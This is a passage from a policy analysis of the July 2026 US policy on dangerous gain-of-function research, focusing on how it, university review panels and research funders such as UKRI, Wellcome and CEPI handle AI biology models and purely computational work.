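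After the grant arrives, the IRE reviews an approved project at least once a year. If any federally funded project begins to look like DGOF research, the investigator must stop at once and tell the agency, the IRE and the institutional contact within 24 hours.

Under the new penalties, investigators and institutions can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life science money for up to five years. Under the 2024 policy, an institution's other life science grants were also at risk, but the policy didn't specify a period of ineligibility. The new penalties can apply to someone who failed to recognise DGOF research as well as to someone who lied about it. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained through false statements.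 CITI Program, which trains university staff in research rules, points out that none of these penalties is automatic. But cautious universities will probably refer too much research, because an unnecessary referral delays a laboratory by some months, while wrongly deciding not to refer could make it ineligible for funding for up to five years.

### The clause on computational research

The policy addresses in silico research in two sentences. It applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that came out of computational work and would count as DGOF or potential DGOF. Purely computational research, including building models and software and even using them to design novel biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of ...".

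A design therefore comes under review when researchers plan to make it. The plan appears in the grant proposal, so reviewers can act before anyone orders DNA, and they don't have to review many harmless modelling projects. But the clause does not cover a dangerous design that one group publishes and another makes.

The exception for entities of concern depends on where the research is done and who does it, not on how dangerous it is. It covers research in a country of concern, and research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. Senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, are to draw up the lists. A harmless study of plant proteins is therefore ineligible for federal money if part of it takes place at a listed institute, but a purely domestic project to design a novel pathogen on a computer is not prohibited.

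It is less clear what counts as involving such an entity. Many AI biology tools come from abroad, and an American scientist might download one built by a listed institute. The definition depends on where the research happens and who does it, so using a downloaded model in the United States probably doesn't count. Agencies should confirm this in their guidance, because many laboratories will face the question.

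Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that, under the policy, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The policy mentions artificial intelligence only in the sentence about this group. It sets no deadline for the group, does not specify its members and does not require it to publish what it learns.

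Section 6.2.2 of the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) gave institutions more guidance. Its voluntary recommendations on dual-use design models applied regardless of who funded the research. Institutions were to weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead and, where necessary, plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly.

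The 2026 policy drops this guidance without replacing it. The loss matters most when universities release models. The 2024 guidance gave a university a reason to review a powerful open design tool before releasing it. Under the new clause, releasing a model counts as purely computational work. A university can still copy the old wording into its own rules.

### Whether computational biologists must attest

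Research that is "not prohibited" is not necessarily exempt, since potential DGOF research is also not prohibited but needs federal review. Other parts of the policy suggest that computational biologists have duties under it. Institutions with federal life science funding must evaluate all their life science research against the policy's definitions, and "life sciences research" explicitly includes bioinformatics and genomics. The harms the policy considers can include an information hazard. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln tells its researchers in *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) that the policy applies to all life science research, including in silico work.

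However, there is a good argument that designing an agent on a computer isn't covered. DGOF and potential DGOF are both defined as research "with a biological agent", and an agent is a physical thing that can cause harm, whereas a sequence in a file can't infect anyone. The policy would also have had little need for a separate sentence about plans to make an agent if designing one on a computer were already covered. CITI Program takes roughly this view, saying that the requirements apply when someone plans to create or modify a covered agent, or when an entity of concern is involved.

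These positions conflict less than they seem to, because evaluating a project is a separate step from finding that it is restricted. The most natural reading is that a computational biologist who applies for federal life science money must evaluate the project and sign the attestation, but will almost always answer that purely computational work is not restricted. The reference to information hazards widens the range of harms that count, but the research must still be done with a biological agent. Having answered no, she would have no reason to go to the IRE, and the federal review body would not see the project unless it audited her answer.

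An agency could clarify in one sentence of guidance whether computational groups must sign the attestation. Until then, a university that lets them skip it risks its funding to spare them a signature. Signing may lead a few researchers to think harder about what they publish, but it gives nobody the power to stop them from publishing.

### Three versions of one project

Suppose a group at an American university has federal money and wants to know whether a virus that infects tomatoes could adapt to peppers.

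If the group only designs variants on a computer, the policy doesn't prohibit the work. The investigator evaluates it and attests that it is not DGOF research, so neither the IRE nor the federal review body needs to approve it. She can publish the sequences and release the model. A general duty might still apply, since institutions must avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security or the safety and security of life science research. But the policy doesn't specify how to recognise such information or who at the university should look for it.

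If the proposal also includes growing the variants in a greenhouse, it becomes a plan to create agents that infect a new host, which is the fifth result on the list. If a pepper virus could do substantial harm to agriculture, the experiment is DGOF research, because the group is deliberately seeking a listed result, and no agency may fund it. The group might redesign the study to use fragments of the virus that cannot infect a plant. If a listed result were still possible, the IRE and the federal review body would examine the new version, and an agency could fund it if they were satisfied. From July 2027 the group would also have to buy its synthetic DNA from a certified supplier, under NIH guidance summarised in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes.

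The policy's requirements also depend on who funds the work. If a foundation paid for the greenhouse work, the policy would not forbid it, but the university would have to identify the project and report it every year to its main federal life science funder. A company with no federal funding could download the published sequences and make the virus without reporting anything under this policy. The government "strongly" encourages such companies to set up equivalent oversight but does not require it, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they later seek federal money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the Select Agent Program is generally the only federal policy of this kind that applies to private research. According to the July policy, stopping all DGOF research would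 take new legislation.

If the group does no laboratory work but shares the design task with a foreign institute on the list of entities of concern, the project cannot receive federal funding. This would be true even if the group replaced the tomato virus with a harmless protein. If the partner were in some other foreign country, the agency could fund the project if it judged oversight there to be good enough.

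### Gaps in the text

The policy is inconsistent about which institutions need an IRE. Its section on responsibilities requires one at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with the potential for DGOF, but its section on implementation requires one at every institution that receives any federal life science funding. FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of American biology societies, follows the broader version, while CITI Program notes the mismatch and expects that agencies may have to resolve it. It is therefore unclear whether a college whose only federal biology grant pays for software to identify birdsong would need a five-member panel and annual training.

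The policy is also unclear about risk mitigation plans. A potential DGOF project needs such a plan before an agency can fund it. Yet under the policy's definition, the plan is not a way to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research". The drafters presumably meant that a project should no longer carry the risk once the plan is in place, but an IRE deciding what to approve needs to know whether that is the intended meaning.

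The policy's publication clause is deliberately weak. If a "publication outlet" asks authors to identify sensitive details in their cover letters, the authors must describe their precautions and the state of the IRE's review. Outlets "should consider" setting up procedures for potential DGOF research, and journal editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. The clause doesn't mention preprint servers. A server may well count as a publication outlet, a term the policy doesn't define, but cover letters and editors are features of journals. As a safeguard, a mitigation plan can include telling journal publishers about a paper before submitting it. Unless the plan also covers preprints, an investigator could follow it and still post the full text on bioRxiv the same day.

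### Whether the government met its deadlines

The policy set a timetable counted from 20 July 2026.

| Due | Task | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | Agencies set up the federal review body | No known announcement |
| 17 November 2026 | Agencies issue guidance to institutions | NIH guidance apparently late |
| 17 November 2026 | Officials publish lists of entities of concern, as appropriate | Unclear |
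| 16 January 2027 | Institutions set up IREs, name contacts and begin training | Not yet due |

The evidence on NIH is indirect. On 24 November, a week after the deadline, Harvard Medical School still had the policy on its watchlist of future changes and was advising researchers to watch for agency guidance. The watchlist's newest entry was from 16 November, so it could have missed a last-minute release. NIH can move quickly, as it did when it published its guidance on DNA synthesis screening eight days after the White House issued that policy.

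Agencies may also have a defence, because the policy gives them 120 days to issue guidance in one place and 180 days in another. NIH committed to the shorter period in its July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). If the longer period applies, the guidance is due on 16 January, the same day that institutions must have their systems running. Universities would then have to build review panels before learning what the agencies expected.

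The suspension under the 2025 order continues until both the guidance and the review body exist, so the delay doesn't leave dangerous research unregulated. NIH has confirmed that everything it has flagged as potential DGOF research stays paused in the meantime. The delay holds up laboratories whose projects might pass review but have no one to review them, and some have waited about a year and a half. Purely computational groups can continue as before.

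### Critics and defenders

Most published criticism concerns laboratory work. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease and biosafety experts said that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Allen Segal, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, would rather see money spent on facilities and training that make such research safe than risk banning work that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. Before the policy came out, however, Reason found that critics of gain-of-function research worried the administration would not impose meaningful limits.

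The government argues that the old system was confusing and left too much to judgement. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, says the change turns "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard" that will help restore public trust. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* calls the change a "paradigm shift" and stresses the independent assessment of risky projects. The policy also expressly permits developing essential medical products and countermeasures against biological weapons.

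Having one policy is simpler than having several, and outside review addresses an old complaint that institutions and funders were judging their own projects. The claim of clarity is harder to accept, because "substantial risk" and "significant negative societal consequences" leave more to judgement than a list of agents did. Institutions also cannot yet tell from the text whether they need a review panel. Agency guidance could fix much of this, but assessing risk will still require judgement.

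The policy may also lead researchers to use AI biology tools more. A group that can't get federal money to alter a virus in the laboratory can still get it to model the same alteration on a computer. Some groups will probably switch, which would be safer for many questions. But it would also move research from the laboratory, where it gets the closest review under the policy, to the computer, where it gets very little. The lack of data that the National Academies noted limits this shift, because models of how viruses behave need laboratory measurements to learn from, and the policy will make some of those measurements harder to get.

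## Reviewing computational projects at the institution

The July 2026 policy lets universities decide whether to review purely computational biology. The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) is poorly suited to this review, although it is the obvious choice.

### Why biosafety committees miss computational work

An IBC learns about a project when a laboratory registers an experiment, and a group that only trains models has no experiment to register. If the group is in a computer science department, its members may not know the committee exists.

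NIH is rewriting the guidelines behind these committees, but the new version probably won't change this. NIH (2025) launched a biosafety modernisation initiative in September 2025 and promised oversight that would keep pace with the science. It released a draft policy in August 2026 that would replace the guidelines entirely, according to its *Request for Comment*. The committees now oversee work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids. Under the draft, they would oversee laboratory research with biohazards in general, according to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026). All four kinds of biohazard listed in the table are physical materials, so a project with no laboratory work still appears to fall outside the committees' oversight. Comments closed on 19 October, and the text may still change.

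The draft could even make computational review harder to add, since committees would have more laboratory projects to review. ABSA International (2026), the association for biosafety professionals, had already urged NIH in March to remove duplicate requirements and keep the administrative burden low.

Reviewers may also lack the expertise to judge a model. A microbiologist can tell whether a biosafety cabinet is suitable for a particular bacterium, but judging a model requires knowing what the training data will let it do and how easily a stranger could retrain it to do something else. Even specialist assessments of AI and biology sometimes lack real experts in AI, according to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*.

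The institutional review entity (IRE), which many universities must set up by January 2027 anyway, is a better candidate. Its job is to judge possible consequences, so a university could add one or two machine learning researchers and voluntarily widen the IRE's remit. Germany offers a precedent for a remit that doesn't depend on biological material. *The Handling of Security Relevant Research in Germany*, from the country's main research funder (DFG) and its national academy (Leopoldina), treats security-relevant research as arising in virtually all disciplines. Its examples include algorithms that find security holes in operating systems.

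### What should trigger a review

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that institutions review a biology model before training if it will learn from sensitive data or if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a dangerous capability.

The data trigger relies on Biosecurity Data Levels, a proposed scale from 0 to 4 that ranks datasets by how much they could help a model acquire capabilities that could be misused. Any dataset above level 0 would trigger a review. This works as a rough guide because models usually do worse on tasks far from their training data. Researchers can also answer questions about data with less guesswork than questions about consequences. But experts still need to define the levels in more detail, so for now a university would have to classify many datasets itself.

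Applying the capability trigger takes more judgement, though less than it would for a chatbot, because many biology models have one purpose, which their developers know from the start. Researchers who set out to predict how a virus might escape immunity, for example, know before they begin that their model may be able to do so. Hanke and colleagues want reviewers to assume that developers will succeed. This approach works less well for foundation models, which are general models that other people adapt to many tasks.

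A plan to build a design already triggers review under federal policy. Releasing model weights is a poor trigger on its own because it would catch many harmless tools. It makes more sense as a second checkpoint for projects that the data or capability trigger has already caught.

Computing power would be the easiest trigger to apply. A 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations, mainly on biological sequences, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a report from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) considers such thresholds a poor proxy for risk because a specialised model can be highly capable after relatively little training. Rivera would use capability thresholds instead, and wanted the White House to write a narrow definition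 of the in silico pathogen research that needs review before funding and before release. The July policy contains no such definition.

### Capabilities of concern

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) published the best-known list of dangerous capabilities in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. They identified which AI capabilities could contribute to each experimental outcome in the 2024 US policy. Those outcomes correspond closely to the seven results in the policy that replaced it, so a university can still use the list.

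| Capability: helping to design or predict changes that... | Closest result in the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| make a pathogen more virulent or a toxin more toxic | 1 (more harmful) |
| undermine existing immunity | 2 (immunity and vaccines) |
| make an agent resist treatment or escape detection | 3 (treatment and detection) |
| make an agent more transmissible, more stable or easier to spread | 4 (stability and spread) |
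| alter the hosts or tissues an agent infects | 5 (hosts and tissues) |
| make a host population more susceptible | 6 (susceptibility) |

These rows cover the nine outcomes in Category 1, the broader group. Category 2, which is about pandemics, covers transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion in humans. It also covers help in making or obtaining eradicated or pandemic-capable pathogens, which roughly matches the seventh outcome. Pannu and colleagues would test for Category 2 first, since a toxin can hurt many people but doesn't spread from person to person.

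Pannu and colleagues prefer capabilities to lists of agents partly because modern biotechnology is modular. Scientists can give one organism a new trait using a part from another, so it is increasingly hard to judge the danger from the organism's name. A list can also make people less vigilant about anything that isn't on it. They would keep lists for controlling physical organisms, where police and export officials need clear lines.

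However, a capability is much harder to check than a name. Pannu and colleagues call their own categories generic and want experts to turn them into standard tests. Fully testing a model that designs new sequences means making and trying some of the designs, which could itself cause an accident. The US government has therefore asked for tests that use harmless stand-ins. A university panel can't develop these tests by itself, so it will have to rely on what the developers intend, what data they use and how the model performs on a computer.

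The list also includes possible future capabilities, and only one of its examples had been fully realised and validated when Pannu and colleagues published it. A panel should therefore ask whether a particular model is likely to have the listed capability, and how well it would perform, before treating a match with the table as a danger.

### When to review and what to decide

Rivera divides the life of a model into five stages: collecting data, initial training, fine-tuning (further training on specialised data), evaluation and release. Reviewers have the most options at the beginning. Before training, they can ask a group to leave out certain data, which takes almost no effort. Once a model exists, they can only limit who uses it and how, and after an open release they cannot do even that. A review just before DNA synthesis can stop a group from making its own designs, but it does not affect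 others who have downloaded the model.

Few developers seem to add safeguards without being asked. Hanke and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,100 biology models, fewer than 1.5% of which had any. A review before training would at least make someone consider whether a model needs safeguards.

The simplest outcome is approval without conditions. A panel could also ask the group to:

- leave sensitive data out of training;
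- keep the weights, data or training code private;
- offer the model only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked;
- run it in a secure computing environment that users can't copy it from;
- omit some details from the paper.

As a last resort, the panel could advise against building the model at all.

Each condition has weaknesses. If the weights are open, someone else can often restore a missing capability by training the model on the data that its developers left out. Checking users is expensive. Rivera argues that the academic groups that build most design tools couldn't afford it, and that current tools probably don't justify it. A panel that requires these checks should therefore say who will pay for them.

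Panels can also postpone part of the decision. Hanke and colleagues suggest "if-then" commitments, in which a group agrees before training that a particular test result will lead to a particular restriction. This is fairer than imposing a new demand just before publication, and it doesn't require reviewers to guess how well the model will work.

### The three-phase model

*Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026), published in December, adapts a three-phase institutional review to AI projects in biology. The phases are identification, risk–benefit analysis, and iterative review and decision. Hattab also turns them into ten tips for researchers, groups and institutions, and acknowledges that experts disagree about how much AI lowers the barriers to misuse.

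*A safety-centric perspective on innovation and risk* (September 2026), an earlier article by Hassan, Anžel, Hattab and colleagues, describes in detail how such a process works. They adapted it from the procedure at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal public health institute.

In the identification phase, the project lead checks the work for dual-use risks, writes down the result and has a second person confirm it. If they find no risk, the process ends unless later results raise a new concern.

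If they do find one, the project lead and the department weigh the risks against the benefits and propose ways to reduce the risks. The institute drops any project with an unacceptable risk. Hassan and colleagues think each institute should write its own questionnaire, so they don't provide a standard one, but they suggest asking about the project's overall benefits and the consequences of failure. For AI projects, they add an early check on what the model will be able to do, and closer review if releasing the model would be risky.

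In the last phase, the heads of the department and the institute read the file and decide. They can consult an ethics and dual-use commission first. If a significant new risk appears later, the project goes back for another assessment.

The original rules, in the Robert Koch Institute's *Dual use potential of life sciences research* (2013), are more specific. They apply even to projects with no formal application, which matters for computational work that needs no grant. Review takes place during planning, during the project and before publication. The head of the institute can ask three in-house experts for written opinions. Anyone who plans to submit a manuscript must show that an assessment took place.

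American universities could copy most of this, but the last phase would be difficult. The Robert Koch Institute is a government body whose head can refuse a project. A university president who told a professor not to publish a model would face a dispute about academic freedom, and probably wouldn't understand the model. A university would do better to give the decision to a panel with some technical knowledge and define the panel's powers in advance. Hassan and colleagues give no figures on how many projects the German process has changed or stopped, so the case for it rests on reasoning rather than results.

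### An invented example

Suppose a computer science group wants to predict which antibody treatments will keep working as a common respiratory virus evolves. It plans to fine-tune an open protein model and publish the new weights. Some of its data come from a public database, and the rest are unpublished measurements from a partner hospital.

The university's form for requesting computing time includes two screening questions, one about data and one about intended capability. The project lead answers yes to the second because a model that predicts which treatments will fail may also predict which changes help the virus escape immunity, which is a Category 2 capability. The IRE takes the case and adds a machine learning researcher from another department.

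| The panel asks | The group answers |
|---|---|
| Could people already do this with open models? | Yes, about as well as with a model trained on the public data alone. The hospital data should make it clearly better. |
| Could someone else obtain the same data? | The public data, yes. The hospital data, no. |
| Will it work for other viruses? | Nobody will know until they train it. |
| Who benefits? | Hospitals choosing treatments, probably within two years. |
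| Do those users need the weights? | No, they only need predictions. Other model developers would want the weights. |

The panel lets the group train two versions of its model. The group may publish the weights of the public-data version if tests show that it doesn't predict well for viruses outside its training data. If it does predict well for them, the weights stay private and the panel meets again. The group keeps the hospital-data version on its own server and sends predictions to hospitals that ask for them, so it doesn't need a full system for checking users.

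In tests, the public-data version predicts other viruses poorly, so the group publishes it. A reasonable panel might have released the hospital-data version too, because the virus is common and mild. It would then have needed to explain why the benefit to other developers justified an irreversible step.

The panel records the capability it considered, the data in each version, the test results and its reasons. It also notes who took part, any conflicts of interest, and what would lead it to reopen the case. The detailed file stays private because explaining what would make a model dangerous can be an information hazard. The panel publishes a short summary without names so that other universities can see how it handled the question.

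If the group had come forward only when its paper was ready, it would probably have trained a single model on all the data. The panel could then have accepted the open release, or asked the group to withhold the weights or train another model.

### How review goes wrong

The process in the example depends on an honest answer from someone with reasons to avoid review. Hanke and colleagues warn that investigators may not flag their own models if they expect extra costs or trouble with future funding. University forms for the 2024 policy had the same weakness. COGR, an association of research institutions, wrote a self-assessment in which researchers marked yes or no on whether someone could directly misuse their work to threaten public health or national security. Few people would describe their own research that way, even after careful thought.

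The reviewers may not be neutral either. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes how NIH has long delegated oversight to committees at the institutions that do the research, and raises doubts about their objectivity. The university benefits from the grants and papers that its committee might delay. Gillum and colleagues cite earlier research in which high-status investigators often resisted safety requirements, and other work on how local relationships and hierarchies help determine whether an institution follows a rule or only appears to. A junior biosafety officer may find it easier to accept a form signed by a famous professor than to question its contents.

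The fullest evidence on how institutions handle dual-use rules comes from a workshop that Gillum and colleagues held in Reno in October 2024. Over two days, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect seven months later. They supported its goals but found its terms so unclear that two institutions could read the same rule in opposite ways. One participant said that the people responsible for the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also objected to new administrative work without new money.

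The participants were experienced, and their complaints were specific. But the organisers had invited them through professional networks, and no one had yet applied the policy they were discussing. The workshop therefore can't show how many hours a review takes or how often committees disagree. It also dealt mostly with laboratory research, which reviewers have decades of practice in assessing. Committees will probably disagree more about computational projects, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

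Several measures could improve consistency. *Mitigating risks from dual use research*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests that NIH check a sample of reviews and publish good examples, and that biosafety committees use a shared online questionnaire. Hanke and colleagues propose having at least two people review each case independently and keeping an anonymised registry of decisions. Researchers could use the registry to measure how often reviewers agree, since that evidence is now missing.

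Delay is a more ordinary problem. In machine learning, a two-month wait can mean that another group publishes first. Researchers may also have no way to appeal a decision they think is wrong. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* notes that the decisions of many institutional review boards, which oversee research on human subjects, are hard to appeal. A university can address both problems by setting a deadline for decisions and naming someone to hear appeals.

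Strict review may also push work elsewhere. Participants at the Reno workshop feared this, and Hanke and colleagues warn of it for models. A professor with a start-up, for example, can train the same model there. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* would apply the same rules to private research. A university cannot do that, but it can require staff to declare models they build at outside companies with university data.

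### Simple triage or no change

The argument for triage, a quick check that sends only a few projects to full review, is that very few projects need attention. Examples from a National Academies workshop on sharing in silico research suggested that most such work is of low concern and only a small portion clearly raises dual-use problems. The Netherlands already has a triage tool for laboratory research, a short web questionnaire described in *Dual-Use Quickscan* that helps life scientists judge whether their work has dual-use potential. Hanke and colleagues suggest building one for biology models.

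Triage could save a lot of time. Suppose a university has 200 computational biology projects a year, two screening questions take ten minutes per project, and a full review takes 20 hours of staff and panel time. Reviewing every project in full would take 4,000 hours. If triage sends four projects to the panel, the total is about 113 hours, including 80 for the full reviews.

Triage will miss some projects because it relies on researchers' own answers. A university could have a second person read a random sample of the negative answers, say 10 of the 196. That would take an afternoon and might show that researchers were misreading a question, though such a small sample would probably miss a single concealed project. The computing form would also miss groups that use their own machines, so the same questions should appear when researchers ask the university to approve a software release.

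The case for leaving committees alone is stronger than advocates of review usually acknowledge. Rivera reports that many developers consider the risks minimal and too poorly defined to justify strict controls, especially since their designs still need extensive laboratory testing. Hassan and colleagues, who favour review, accept that credible misuse is largely limited to states and other well-resourced groups, which don't need an American university's model if they can train their own. Hanke and colleagues add that new duties without new staff could weaken institutions' existing reviews.

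This is a good argument against giving IBCs new duties while NIH is expanding their existing ones. It is less persuasive against adding two questions to an existing form and sending a few cases a year to a panel that the university must create anyway. Rivera replies to the developers that better tools will need less laboratory testing, and that identifying a threat at the design stage is more effective than waiting for physical harm. A university still unsure could ask the questions for a year without letting the panel impose conditions. It would learn how many projects meet the triggers, how long the reviews take and whether two reviewers reach the same answer.

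## Setting conditions on research grants

Funders learn about computational projects before the work starts because applicants send them a written plan, whereas a university that wants to review such projects has to find them first. A funder can ask what might go wrong, pay for safeguards, write terms into the contract and stop paying a group that breaks them. A university panel can ask the same questions, but it rarely has money to offer or withdraw.

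### How far a funder's power goes

A funder has the most power over a research group before it awards a grant, and less as the group spends the money. The group usually releases its model near the end, when the funder has little money left to withhold. A funder could keep back the final payment until the group has met the grant's release terms, or count a breach against later applications. Wellcome, a large British health research charity, states in *Responsible conduct of research* that institutions that break its funding policies may face sanctions.

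The British funders BBSRC, MRC and the Wellcome Trust conceded in *Managing risks of research misuse* (2015) that changes to the application process would not stop someone who set out to do harm, or identify risks that emerged later. Progress reports can pick up new risks, but they will not stop a researcher who is determined to lie.

Grant conditions also don't apply to developers who work without grants. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, point out that companies built some of the leading biology models, including Google DeepMind's AlphaFold series, and expect industry's share to grow as training takes more computing power. They therefore want governments to require evaluation of the riskiest models, whoever pays for them. Funders could still reach much of the published work if national funders in a few countries set similar terms. Of 59 publications on biology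 models that Bloomfield and colleagues examined, 83% had authors in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany.

Private investors could set conditions too, but few seem to. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* reports that philanthropies and investors often have little or no biosecurity protection. ImpactAlpha's *With oversight lagging, biotech VCs must lead on safety*, an opinion piece, says that some investors have begun asking companies about containment, incident response and internal oversight. Investors would probably learn little from asking about containment at a start-up that only trains models, since it does no lab work.

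### UKRI's statement

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the public body that includes Britain's seven research councils. Two of them, BBSRC for biology and MRC for medicine, replaced their 2015 statement in October 2025. In *UKRI/BBSRC Policy Updates and UKRI Funding Service Function Changes*, Perez Vallejos (2025) forwarded a notice to University of Nottingham staff that the new rules might later cover all of UKRI's life science funding. UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last updated on 2 June 2026, now applies to everything UKRI funds, at home or abroad, including tools and technologies that overlap with biology or medicine. It would therefore cover a computer science grant to build a protein model.

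The statement covers research that aims to do good but that someone could use for harm, or that could cause harm through an accident. Its examples fall into three groups: harmful agents, engineered organisms, and predictive, computational and synthesis technologies. The last group includes:

- using AI in research on pathogens or toxins, such as AI that designs experiments without human intervention;
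- sharing data on known or anticipated "sequences of concern", a term from the UK's DNA screening guidance;
- giving "unrestricted access" to tools that may enable research with misuse risk.

The example about access is the most unusual. The US policy of July 2026 lets a group release a model without approval. UKRI doesn't forbid open release either, but applicants who plan it must now consider how people might misuse the tool. The wording is very broad, since almost any good protein model "may enable" worrying research. UKRI sets no threshold and relies on applicants and reviewers to respond proportionately.

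| | Before the award | During and after the project |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Identify misuse risks, consider safer methods first, and show that the benefits significantly outweigh the risks | Review the risks regularly, tell UKRI about significant changes, and share results responsibly |
| Institutions | Show that they have suitable facilities, governance and risk management | Keep monitoring for new risks and give staff a way to raise concerns |
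| Expert reviewers | Judge whether the work is justified and whether the applicant has dealt with risks and alternatives | None listed |
| UKRI | Seek expert advice, ask for a formal risk assessment, or make the money depend on a local committee's review | Follow up on risk management where the award terms allow it |

Researchers "must" consider safer alternatives, but UKRI only encourages them to get independent advice before they begin. Work overseas has to meet UK standards or local ones, whichever are stricter. The statement does not require a group to test a model before releasing it, although UKRI could require this as a special condition of an award.

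Most applicants will encounter the policy as a question on a form. According to UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*, the new question asks them to think about their tools, all their intended outputs and "scenarios beyond intended applications". The last part is useful for AI models because the intended application of a vaccine design tool, for example, is nearly always harmless, and answers about intentions alone would not show how the tool could be misused.

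### Promises and penalties

UKRI promises that "declaring potential misuse risks will not prejudice funding decisions". The sensible reading is that admitting a risk doesn't count against an applicant who has a good plan for dealing with it. A declaration can still affect the decision, because UKRI funds risky work only if the safeguards are adequate, and it asks reviewers whether the work is justified at all.

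Even that promise may be hard to keep. Reviewers rank proposals against one another, and one with a page about misuse might lose half a mark because it seems troublesome, without even the reviewer realising why. UKRI could test its promise by publishing how many applicants declare a risk and whether they succeed as often as applicants with similar scientific scores who declare none.

The US system relies on prohibition and penalties. An investigator who wrongly attests that her project is unrestricted risks her funding, but if she correctly declares dangerous gain-of-function research, she can't have the grant. This gives her strong reasons to answer truthfully, but also to convince herself that her project isn't restricted. Because the US rules rarely restrict purely computational work, funders learn very little about it from these attestations, even when investigators answer honestly.

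No one appears to have compared how honestly researchers answer under the two systems. For AI biology tools, the British approach will probably lead researchers to disclose more, because a funder mostly needs to hear about doubts. A penalty works best when there is a definite fact to conceal, such as an experiment that someone has already planned. An applicant who half suspects that her model could help someone enhance a virus has no such fact to conceal, and she is more likely to mention the suspicion if doing so means writing an extra paragraph than if it means losing the project. But UKRI's statement includes no specific penalty for leaving out a known risk. A funder could add one for deliberate concealment while still protecting honest declarations.

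A funder could also give institutions a reason to disclose weak spots in their biosecurity by helping to pay for improvements. In its compliance form, CEPI (2026), a coalition that funds vaccine development against epidemics, invites grant holders to name areas where investment would improve biosecurity and says that it will consider paying.

### What other funders ask

Wellcome's rules are similar to UKRI's and firmer in places. Its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* covers computational and AI research that could pose a risk. Researchers must describe the risks in their application, seek independent expert advice and report significant changes. Institutions must show that they have considered how to use technologies such as AI design tools responsibly.

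Wellcome also lists computer models among the lower-risk methods that researchers should consider instead of laboratory work. This is usually good advice, but a funder may steer a group towards a computer model for safety and then need to ask how the group will use it.

The European Commission's 2021 guidance on misuse, which UKRI cites for its definition, covers well-intentioned research whose materials, methods or knowledge could harm people, animals or the environment. Because the definition includes methods and knowledge, it can apply to a model or dataset that exists only on a computer.

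The International Bio Funders Compact is a voluntary pledge that NTI and CEPI launched in June 2024. Signatories promise to review biosecurity and biosafety before funding research, check compliance afterwards, write an implementation plan, put someone in charge and share good practice. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) also suggests contract terms, including a duty to report accidents and near misses, review of publications, and suspension of funding for major violations. The compact covers computational research only once digital designs become physical materials, so it leaves out a group that only publishes a model.

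NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* (2025) describes "a growing coalition of funders". NTI still lists only the three original signatories (CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio), although the coalition's meetings may be growing.

NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), written to help funders keep the pledge, has the same gap. It consists of a quick screen, a detailed assessment and a set of safeguards. The first question in the screen is whether the research is entirely computational. If it is, the guide refers funders to whatever other guidelines they have, because NTI is still developing its own. The guide also excludes AI-enabled design that could lead to physical organisms or sequences, for which NTI plans a separate framework.

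CEPI has gone furthest on AI. Its February 2026 form, *AI tool risk identification*, covers language models, biology models, software that links the two, and agents. Applicants score how much their tool could help an expert do harm, how much it could help a non-expert, and how autonomously it works. They also weigh benefits against risks, justify any plan to make the tool fully open source, and say whether their budget includes safety testing. CEPI can accept the project, ask for more information, add oversight, escalate it or reject it. If a tool's risk is high or uncertain, CEPI may require an outside evaluation or limits on access.

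An American programme shows how a funder can tailor such questions to one field. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Biomolecular Grammar for Protein Aggregation Modulation and Intervention* (2026) is a federal health agency's call for AI tools that predict how proteins misfold in conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. It bars research on disease-causing prions, the infectious misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease. Applicants must complete a gain-of-function questionnaire and plan how to keep the data, algorithms and findings they share from helping someone with destructive aims. The call came out six months before the July policy and requires applicants to say more about computational outputs than that policy does.

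### Five possible conditions

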